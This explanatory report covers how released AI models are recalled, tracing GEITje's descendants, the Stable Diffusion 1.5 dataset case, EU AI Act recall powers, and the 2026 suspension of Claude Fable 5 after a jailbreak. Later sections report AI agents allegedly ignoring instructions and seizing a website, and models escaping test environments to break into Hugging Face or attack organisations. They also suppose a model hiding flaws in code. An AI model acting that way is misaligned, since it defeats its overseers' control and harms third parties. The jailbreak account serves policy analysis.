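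- **A merged model.** Hugging Face's *Mistral-NeuralBeagle14-GEITje* page gives the recipe for blending the same chat version with another descendant of Mistral 7B. The proportions vary from layer to layer, so some weights come entirely from GEITje and others are mixtures.
- **A fine-tuned model.** Bram Vanroy trained GEITje further to make GEITje 7B Ultra, a better conversationalist. Ollama's *GEITje 7B Ultra* page, on another site for downloading models, shows 3,997 downloads of a converted copy.
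- **A second generation.** Another developer fine-tuned GEITje 7B Ultra to answer questions about the Dutch government and called the result GovLLM-7B-ultra.

Even the original model may have remained available. In May 2026, Featherless, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers, still listed it as "Warm" on its *GEITje-7B* (2023) page, which suggests that customers could use it.

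GEITje's answers also went into a public training dataset. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) describes how Vanroy paired them with GPT-4's answers to the same questions and always marked GPT-4's as better. Deleting GEITje's weights leaves this text public, although a model trained to avoid GEITje's answers is unlikely to learn much of a Dutch novel from them.

It isn't clear that all these descendants infringe copyright. BREIN's announcement concerns the books used to train GEITje and does not mention any passage the model reproduced. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the OpenAI case, a descendant would contain an unlawful copy only if someone could still extract recognisable text from it. Compression or merging might have destroyed some of what GEITje had memorised.

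A week later, the creator of a second Dutch model built on Mistral 7B took it offline without further discussion after BREIN asked where the training data came from and threatened to sue if he lacked the rights to it. Such threats are an effective way to stop hobbyists from publishing models, but neither of BREIN's announcements mentions action against descendants of either model.

### Models in the dark

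Graßhoff and colleagues call descendants like these "models in the dark", meaning models built from an earlier one with too little transparency for people to trace them. In the supply chain they describe, a data provider supplies the training data, a developer trains the model, a distributor passes it on, and a host runs it for users. The distributor and the host may each fine-tune it on their own data. The chain sometimes loops back, with one model's output becoming training data for another.

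Companies and developers in this chain typically know little about anyone more than one step away. A developer may know who received the model directly, but has no contract with their customers and no reason to hear from them. For example, Featherless' page for *GovLLM-7B-ultra* lists GEITje 7B Ultra and the Mistral architecture as its origins, but omits GEITje-7B, the model that BREIN had removed. A user might guess the connection from the name, but many descendants have names that don't show it.

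A person who wants their data erased may therefore complain to the wrong company. Complaining to the original developer leaves the data in models built from the original, while complaining to the company whose chatbot they used leaves it in the earlier models, which anybody can use to build another chatbot.

The GDPR's duty to tell others about a request depends on how the company supplied the model, as Graßhoff and colleagues explain.

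| How the company supplies the model | Its duty towards others | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only as a hosted service | None, since nobody else has the weights | Changing its own model |
| To selected recipients | Tell each recipient about the erasure or correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | Sending every recipient a new file of many gigabytes |
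| To the public | Take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request, considering technology and cost (Article 17(2)) | Finding them, when people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times |

Graßhoff and colleagues find no comparable duty to tell the public about corrections. If an open-weight model falsely calls someone a murderer, that person would therefore do better to demand erasure rather than correction, if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies. CNIL advises publishers to supply an updated version and require its use by contract. This suits models given to selected recipients, but the publisher of a free download often doesn't know who has downloaded it.

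These duties also have limited effect, because telling a recipient about a request doesn't change the recipient's copy. A business that receives the message has its own duties under the GDPR, including passing the message on to anyone it supplied. If one business in the chain doesn't pass it on, no one further along is told. The GDPR doesn't apply to someone who runs the model for purely private purposes.

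Graßhoff and colleagues suggest that publishers could build in an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software, but they expect limited bandwidth and weak enforcement to hinder it. Bandwidth seems the smaller problem, since recipients have already downloaded the model once. Enforcement is harder because weights are a data file, which users can run with a program that never checks for updates.

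An update could even leave the person who requested it worse off, because anyone who kept the old file and downloads the new one has what they need for the comparison attack that Wu and colleagues developed.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the dataset behind it

Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text, with funding from Stability AI. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

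LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled the list, took it down the same day. LAION cleaned the list by comparing its entries with lists of digital fingerprints from child protection organisations, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, many of them probably dead by then. It released the cleaned list, with about 5.5 billion links, as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024.

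People who had LAION's old list of links could compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one left out. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison would not reveal which few were illegal. The correction was well designed because people could clean their own copies without downloading everything again or seeing the illegal material.

LAION's new dataset had no effect on models that developers had already trained. LAION urged laboratories to switch to it but recommended nothing for their existing models. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report had said that models trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible".

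Stable Diffusion 1.5 very likely learned from some of the illegal images. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* implies that the first stage of training used about 485 million pictures, roughly a quarter of the English part of LAION-5B. LAION later found several hundred suspect links in that part. Retraining on the cleaned list would remove those images, but the model might still be able to produce new ones, since it can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned from adult pornography. A second version of Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out most sexual images, goes further towards solving this problem.

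Runway's original page stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford report. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model was downloaded more than six million times in its last month there. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after the researcher David Evan Harris asked why it was still public. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The timing makes Harris's question a more likely trigger, but there is no sign of a legal order.

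David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, had hoped to persuade legitimate platforms to stop offering the model so that it would disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet (Fortune, 2023). But users uploaded copies to Hugging Face itself, including one labelled an "archival re-upload". Some software that loaded the model from Runway's address stopped working, so a user warned others to switch to another copy.

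Civitai, another hosting site, kept the model and hundreds of models derived from it. It told IEEE Spectrum that it knew nothing about the training data and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Its claim about the training data is hard to accept, because the model's documentation names LAION-5B.

### What a hosting site can do

A hosting site controls the copies on its own servers, so a court or a regulator with recall powers could usefully direct an order at it. Sites have several tools for limiting the spread of a model:

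- **Removal** stops new downloads from one page. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it does not tolerate child abuse material, but it left Stable Diffusion 1.5 up until Runway removed it. To remove a model completely, the site also has to look for re-uploads and descendants.
- **Gating** makes people identify themselves before they download. Researchers who want Re-LAION-5B must submit their affiliation and agree to conditions. A publisher who gates a model from the start has a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, which makes the GDPR's duty to inform them much easier to carry out.
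- **Warnings** tell visitors why a file has gone. Rijgersberg's notice does this well, but people who already have the model may never return to the page.
- **Version records** let users choose between a fixed version of a model and the current one, which Hugging Face calls "main". A program set to "main" can receive corrected weights at its next download. A program set to a fixed version continues to receive the old weights for as long as the site keeps them, so the site also has to delete those from the page's history.
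- **Ancestry records** show which models descend from which. After Rijgersberg deleted his chat model, its page still listed five compressed versions, and an earlier copy of Hugging Face's *GEITje-7B* page listed 12 fine-tuned and four compressed ones.

Ancestry records have the most unused potential. When someone withdraws a model, Hugging Face could use them to notify the publisher of every listed descendant, though it does not appear to have done so for GEITje. But the records have gaps. The family tree on TensorBlock's page lists only Mistral 7B as an ancestor, so an automatic search for GEITje's descendants could miss the files there, even though the page's title contains "GEITje".

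Each site can also track only the members of a model's family that it hosts. GEITje and its descendants appeared on at least three sites, and a notice from Hugging Face would not reach someone who had downloaded a copy from Ollama.

### Can a licence force people to update?

Some developers of open-weight models have tried to solve the problem through licence terms. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. BigCode imposed a similar condition on people who downloaded its dataset of computer code.

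No one is publicly known to have enforced such a clause against a user. Normally only the licensor could do so, and it would have to find the user and show that continuing with the old version was unreasonable. A person whose photograph is in the training data would struggle to rely on the licence because they are not a party to it. The licensor has little to gain from suing people who downloaded a free model, unless a court or regulator holds it responsible for their copies.

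The clause also works only if the latest version is the corrected one. Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 without publishing a cleaned replacement. Stability AI says it filtered the training data for its later models, but a user could argue that these are different products, and many people preferred version 1.5.

GEITje's licence, Apache 2.0, is even less useful. It contains no duty to update, and its permission to copy and modify the model is irrevocable, so Rijgersberg could stop distributing GEITje but could not withdraw permission already given. However, he could only give permission for his own work, so if a copy of GEITje contains recognisable passages from a novel, the novelist can still act against whoever distributes it.

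Update clauses are more promising for a company that supplies weights to a few paying businesses, because it knows who they are and can refuse to supply the next model to a customer still running the old one.

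## How does a safety recall of a released model work?

The best-documented safety recall of a released AI model lasted 19 days. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone the same day, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with a new filter. The government relied on export controls because the United States has no federal law written for recalling AI models. The European Union has such a law, which its regulators have been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, but they had not publicly recalled any model by early December.

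### What the AI Act means by withdrawal and recall

The EU's AI Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a withdrawal aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall concerns a system that deployers already have, and aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Deployers are the businesses, authorities and people who use a system for non-private purposes.

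Suppose a company has sold 40 hospitals a program that reads X-rays. If the company stops selling the program, that is a withdrawal, and the hospitals can keep using their copies. Disabling those copies as well would be a recall. The two are nearly the same for a chatbot on the provider's own servers, because ending the service also ends its use. They differ most for an open-weight model, because the publisher can withdraw the files but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

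Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning complete products, but the European Commission's recall power concerns models, and the Act does not define the recall of a model. A court would probably apply the same definitions by analogy, but it would still have to decide how much the developer must do. If companies have built a hosted model into their products, the developer can stop all of those products from using it by cutting off access. If the companies have downloaded the weights, the developer could argue that it only has to delete its own files and send out a notice.

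### High-risk systems

The Act's most explicit duty to recall falls on providers of high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to *Article 20* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider with reason to think that such a system breaks the rules must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and tell the authorities.

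The duty applies to any breach of the Act, so it could cover a harmless system with poor documentation. The provider initially decides which measure is appropriate, and poor documentation would rarely justify a recall.

These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. Some providers will find them hard to carry out. For example, a company that builds a hiring tool on another company's chatbot model will be responsible for the tool, but it cannot repair a fault in weights it does not control. It can add a filter, move to another snapshot or change supplier.

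### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under separate rules that the Commission enforces itself, through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request three kinds of measures from a provider where this is "necessary and appropriate":

- Compliance with the provider's basic duties, which include keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy.
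- Steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU.
- Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines for providers that intentionally or negligently fail to carry out a requested measure. A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion.

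Only the second item mentions an evaluation. Read literally, Article 93 allows the Commission to have a model recalled without evaluating it first, though the Commission would still have to show that the recall was necessary and appropriate. The basic duties include copyright, so Article 93 covers more than safety.

The Commission is likely to begin by talking to the provider. It can hold a structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls its technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient.

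The Commission also has a faster procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted in July, lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the provider must appear on first examination to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement). The Commission therefore could not use this procedure for a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule, and would have to rely on Article 93.

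The same regulation lets the Commission's evaluators demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the servers it runs on, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would let it watch their tests.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. It had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press for *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Establishing that a leading model is dangerous enough to recall, when its developer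 disagrees, takes many more people than the very few needed to order the recall.

### Has the Commission started to use it?

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Four days earlier, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) had reported that the Commission was looking into a May incident in which thousands of these agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a website.

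Regnier was describing what the law allows and did not name a model that the Commission wanted to recall. Cornelißen (2026) calls the statement a threat in the headline, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, but considers a recall unlikely. By then the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Regnier said some requests were about safety and security, and others about copyright and transparency.

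The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from two days earlier that investigations of both companies could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The requests concerned models that had got out of test environments, with OpenAI's breaking into Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacking three organisations.

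A recall would do little about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, by OpenAI's own account, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in that attack. OpenAI had never put the model on the market, so it could not withdraw it.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests at all. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Andrš argues that companies can't assume an internal model is exempt. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg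 report, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a failure seems more likely to support a fine or an order to reduce risks than a recall.

### The American bills

Congress had not given any American agency a comparable power by early December 2026, but its members had made three major proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

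The proposals differ in how much else they require. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

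Approval before release would prevent some recalls, but others would still be needed. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic released it, but the order to suspend access came three days after the release.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI in cyber defence. The dates below come from two Anthropic announcements, the first of which is the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

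| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| Friday 12 June | At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic receives an export control directive. It disables both models for all customers. |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Anthropic says that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms will follow as quickly as possible. |

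The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. With its safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models only for foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately, so the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all customers.

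A company can limit a recall to particular users only if it can identify them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and tells AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to evaluate users' nationality. Such checks would have kept Fable 5 available to Americans in June, but the company would have had to collect proof of nationality from a very large number of people, most of whom would never be affected by an order.

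Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. OpenAI had rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version, but Anthropic did not do this with Fable 5, so customers had to switch to a different model themselves. Switching was probably easier than it would have been a year later, because nobody had been using Fable 5 for more than three days. Cornelißen advises software developers to prepare for the next such case by making the model a configuration setting, so that they can change it without rebuilding the product.

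### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic repaired the product with an output filter, a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds against the reported technique over 99% of the time. If it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The company described no change to the weights, so the model it restored on 1 July was apparently the same one it had switched off on 12 June, with a different check around it.

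A 99% success rate is good, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse, so the true figure could be much lower. Anthropic also says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

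The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin. A small jailbreak may therefore reach only the harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic had made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and even before the suspension many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

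Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes false alarms less annoying because the user still gets an answer. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report and produced the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the repair can't have made much difference for those vulnerabilities, since it moved the requests from one model that could fulfil them to another. It may still have been worth doing, because a similar request could lead Fable 5 to something that Opus 4.8 could not manage.

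### Was the order justified?

The Trump administration gave national security as its reason. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models' safeguards against malicious use, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

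This concern was reasonable in general. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities, so a flaw in them matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's safeguards. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the time it returned.

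Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and unlocked no special capability. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. The company disagreed that such a minor finding justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

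Anthropic has the better argument about the reported jailbreak, because taking Fable 5 offline does not stop an attacker who can get the same result from Haiku 4.5. But comparing the models took time, and a government that has just learned of a flaw in the safeguards of an unusually capable model has some reason to act before testing is complete. A suspension of a few days for testing would be easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks.

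Most of what outsiders know about the jailbreak also comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. The company said that the government's letter contained no specific details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought the original safeguards were very strong, which makes the order harder to understand.

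Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, the company had more warning than it implied in its statement of 12 June. Relations between the company and the government were already bad, because the Department of Defense had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after it refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

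Outside critics objected mainly to the procedure. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports a wave of criticism. Policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer called the order "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". In *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (R Street Institute, 2026), they argue that companies will delay new models if the government keeps using export controls arbitrarily and without explanation.

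Their criticism stands even if the government was right about the danger. A developer that doesn't know what triggered an order can't tell which fault to repair or what it must prove to get its model back. The EU's procedure is slower, but it would give a developer much of that information.

### A hosted model with a fault outside the weights

The suspension shows that a provider can switch off a hosted model within hours, keep its weights, and return it to users in under three weeks with a new filter. Users did not have to install anything, or take anything in for repair as owners of recalled cars do. But this was an easy case in several ways.

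The fault was in the safeguards, so Anthropic could repair it without changing the model itself. If Fable 5 had instead learned to insert hidden flaws into the programs it wrote for users, a classifier would have struggled to detect them, because the requests would have been ordinary and the flaws hard to see. Anthropic might have had to train the model further or replace it, then convince the government that the flaws were gone. The June episode does not show how long that would take.

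Anthropic and a few large cloud companies also controlled access to the model. Kimi K2.7, another model Anthropic tested, could find the same vulnerabilities. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier K2 models. If people have downloaded K2.7's weights too, an order to Moonshot could not disable their copies.

No one challenged the order in court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with it but complied within hours, and got its models back by working with the government. A company with fewer other products might have sued, and a judge would then have had to decide whether export controls can provide a legal basis for a recall.

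### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common standard for judging this. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
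| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works for narrow targets only | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works at the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online |

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on capability gain and breadth. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, or at least clarified what the two sides disagreed about. But the outline includes no formula for combining the four scores, and no threshold at which a company should take a model offline or a government should order it to.

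The first criterion also adopts Anthropic's position in the dispute, because it compares a jailbreak with what other models can already do. This makes sense for judging the effect of one recall. Over several years it could be too lenient, since each new model raises the baseline developers use to judge the next jailbreak. A regulator might reasonably also want a fixed limit, such as one on any help with attacks on power grids.

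Anthropic intends to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. For the most severe, such as one attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to begin introducing preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws. It has promised the government early access to its most capable new models, rapid notice of significant jailbreaks, and the chance to test new safeguards independently.

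These preparations are useful for a recall because a company must read reports before it can respond to them. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic would score the jailbreaks of its own models. The company called the framework a work in progress and promised more details soon. It is unclear how much progress the partners have made since then.

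## Would tools built for erasure and takedown serve a safety recall?

Tools built for erasure and takedown would help a company find and replace the affected versions of a model, but they would be much less useful for working out what is wrong with it or showing that a repair has worked. Cars make a good comparison, because a United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates, and the robotaxi company Waymo has recalled its driving software several times.

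### What the law requires of car makers

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in January 2021, covers vehicles that permit software updates. The countries that apply it include the EU's members, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. An authority may approve a new type of vehicle only if the manufacturer has satisfactory procedures for managing updates (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 156*, 2021). The certificate for those procedures lasts at most three years. The authority can withdraw its approval of the vehicle if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021, the Spanish text in the EU's Official Journal).

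Three of the requirements matter most for a recall:

- Version identification: the manufacturer must be able to identify every version of the software in an approved system, with checksums or similar data that reveal whether anyone has altered a file. An inspector must be able to read the version, or a code that stands for it, through the car's standard diagnostic port.
- Affected vehicles: the manufacturer must be able to find the vehicles that need an update, list them, and confirm that the update suits each one's last known configuration. It must be able to give these records to the authorities, including for a recall.
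- Failed updates: if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous version or enter a safe state, meaning a way of operating without an unreasonable level of risk. The update may start only if the vehicle has enough power for this recovery as well.

The manufacturer must also record what each update is for, which systems it may affect, and that it passed verification and validation. Amendments became binding in June 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) notes that manufacturers may have to change their update systems to meet them.

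Tesla had been sending over-the-air updates to its cars for years before the regulation made version records and a recovery procedure conditions of selling a car. Neither data protection law nor copyright law has set equivalent conditions for AI models.

The duty to restore the previous version applies only when an update fails to install. It does not cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly, so a manufacturer could comply with the whole regulation and still be unable to return its fleet to last month's software.

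A version code for an AI product would have to cover the router and safety classifiers as well as the weights. Anthropic's model IDs do not cover all three.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's American robotaxis are not subject to the UN regulation, but US law requires the company to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an update introduced a fault into 3,067 vehicles. After stopping for a school bus, a car would sometimes drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

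The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking a school bus and moved the car out of the way.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release across most of its fleet. |
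| 22 September | The first known incident occurs, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents, identify the fault and write a fix. |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out the fix without waiting for the next regular release. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles in stages. |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall. |
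| 10 December | It files the report. |

Waymo therefore took eight weeks from the first known incident to the last repaired car, and the formal recall began after it had finished the repairs. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had no owners to notify because it owns every affected vehicle, much as the provider of a hosted model controls every copy.

The repair may not have been enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing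 the fix. NHTSA has yet to determine why. Waymo may have repaired the fault it found and missed another that produces the same visible behaviour.

Showing that a rare fault is gone takes a lot of evidence. If the fault occurs with probability p at each encounter with a school bus, the chance of n encounters without it is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 encounters, so Waymo would need roughly that many in a row without a violation to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000.

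### Restricting the cars before repairing them

In two other recalls, Waymo stopped its cars from entering dangerous situations long before it had a repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

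In June, Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving because of closed construction zones while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA. But in October and early November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

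An AI developer could restrict a model in the same way, for example by disabling its web access or its ability to run programs. This would be less drastic than switching off the whole model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But it would help only if the harm depended on the disabled function, and it would not stop a model from giving dangerous advice in a chat.

### Planned changes and security updates

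The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device get future changes approved in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company might get approval to retrain a stroke detector on images from new scanners. It could then release, without a new application, any version that reaches a stated accuracy. The FDA and the company therefore agree on what counts as proof before anything goes wrong, but only for changes the company foresaw.

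The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where suitable for the product, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

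The Act also requires manufacturers to list the main software components in each product, so that they can check whether they use a shared component when someone finds a flaw in it. A similar list for open-weight models would make it far easier to trace the descendants of a withdrawn model such as GEITje. However, the Act probably does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. It is also about security flaws, and many dangerous model behaviours are not security flaws.

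### Five tests for a recall

These rules and cases suggest five things a company must be able to do in a recall:

1. Find every affected copy. UN Regulation No. 156 requires this for cars, and Waymo could do it easily because it owns its fleet.
2. Stop the harm quickly. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood incident.
3. Repair the cause. Waymo's engineers traced the school bus fault to one change in one release, but had no final repair for the closed freeway lanes.
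4. Prove the repair. NHTSA was still asking about the school bus fix a year after Waymo installed it.
5. Avoid new faults. The school bus fault itself came from an update that was meant to improve the software.

The table applies the tests to five tools as used on a large language model. The entries are judgements based on the cases and experiments described so far.

| Tool | Find every copy | Stop the harm quickly | Repair the cause | Prove the repair | Avoid new faults |
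|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Needs a list of every product and channel that uses the model | Yes, within hours | No | Nothing to prove until service resumes | Yes, but users lose the model |
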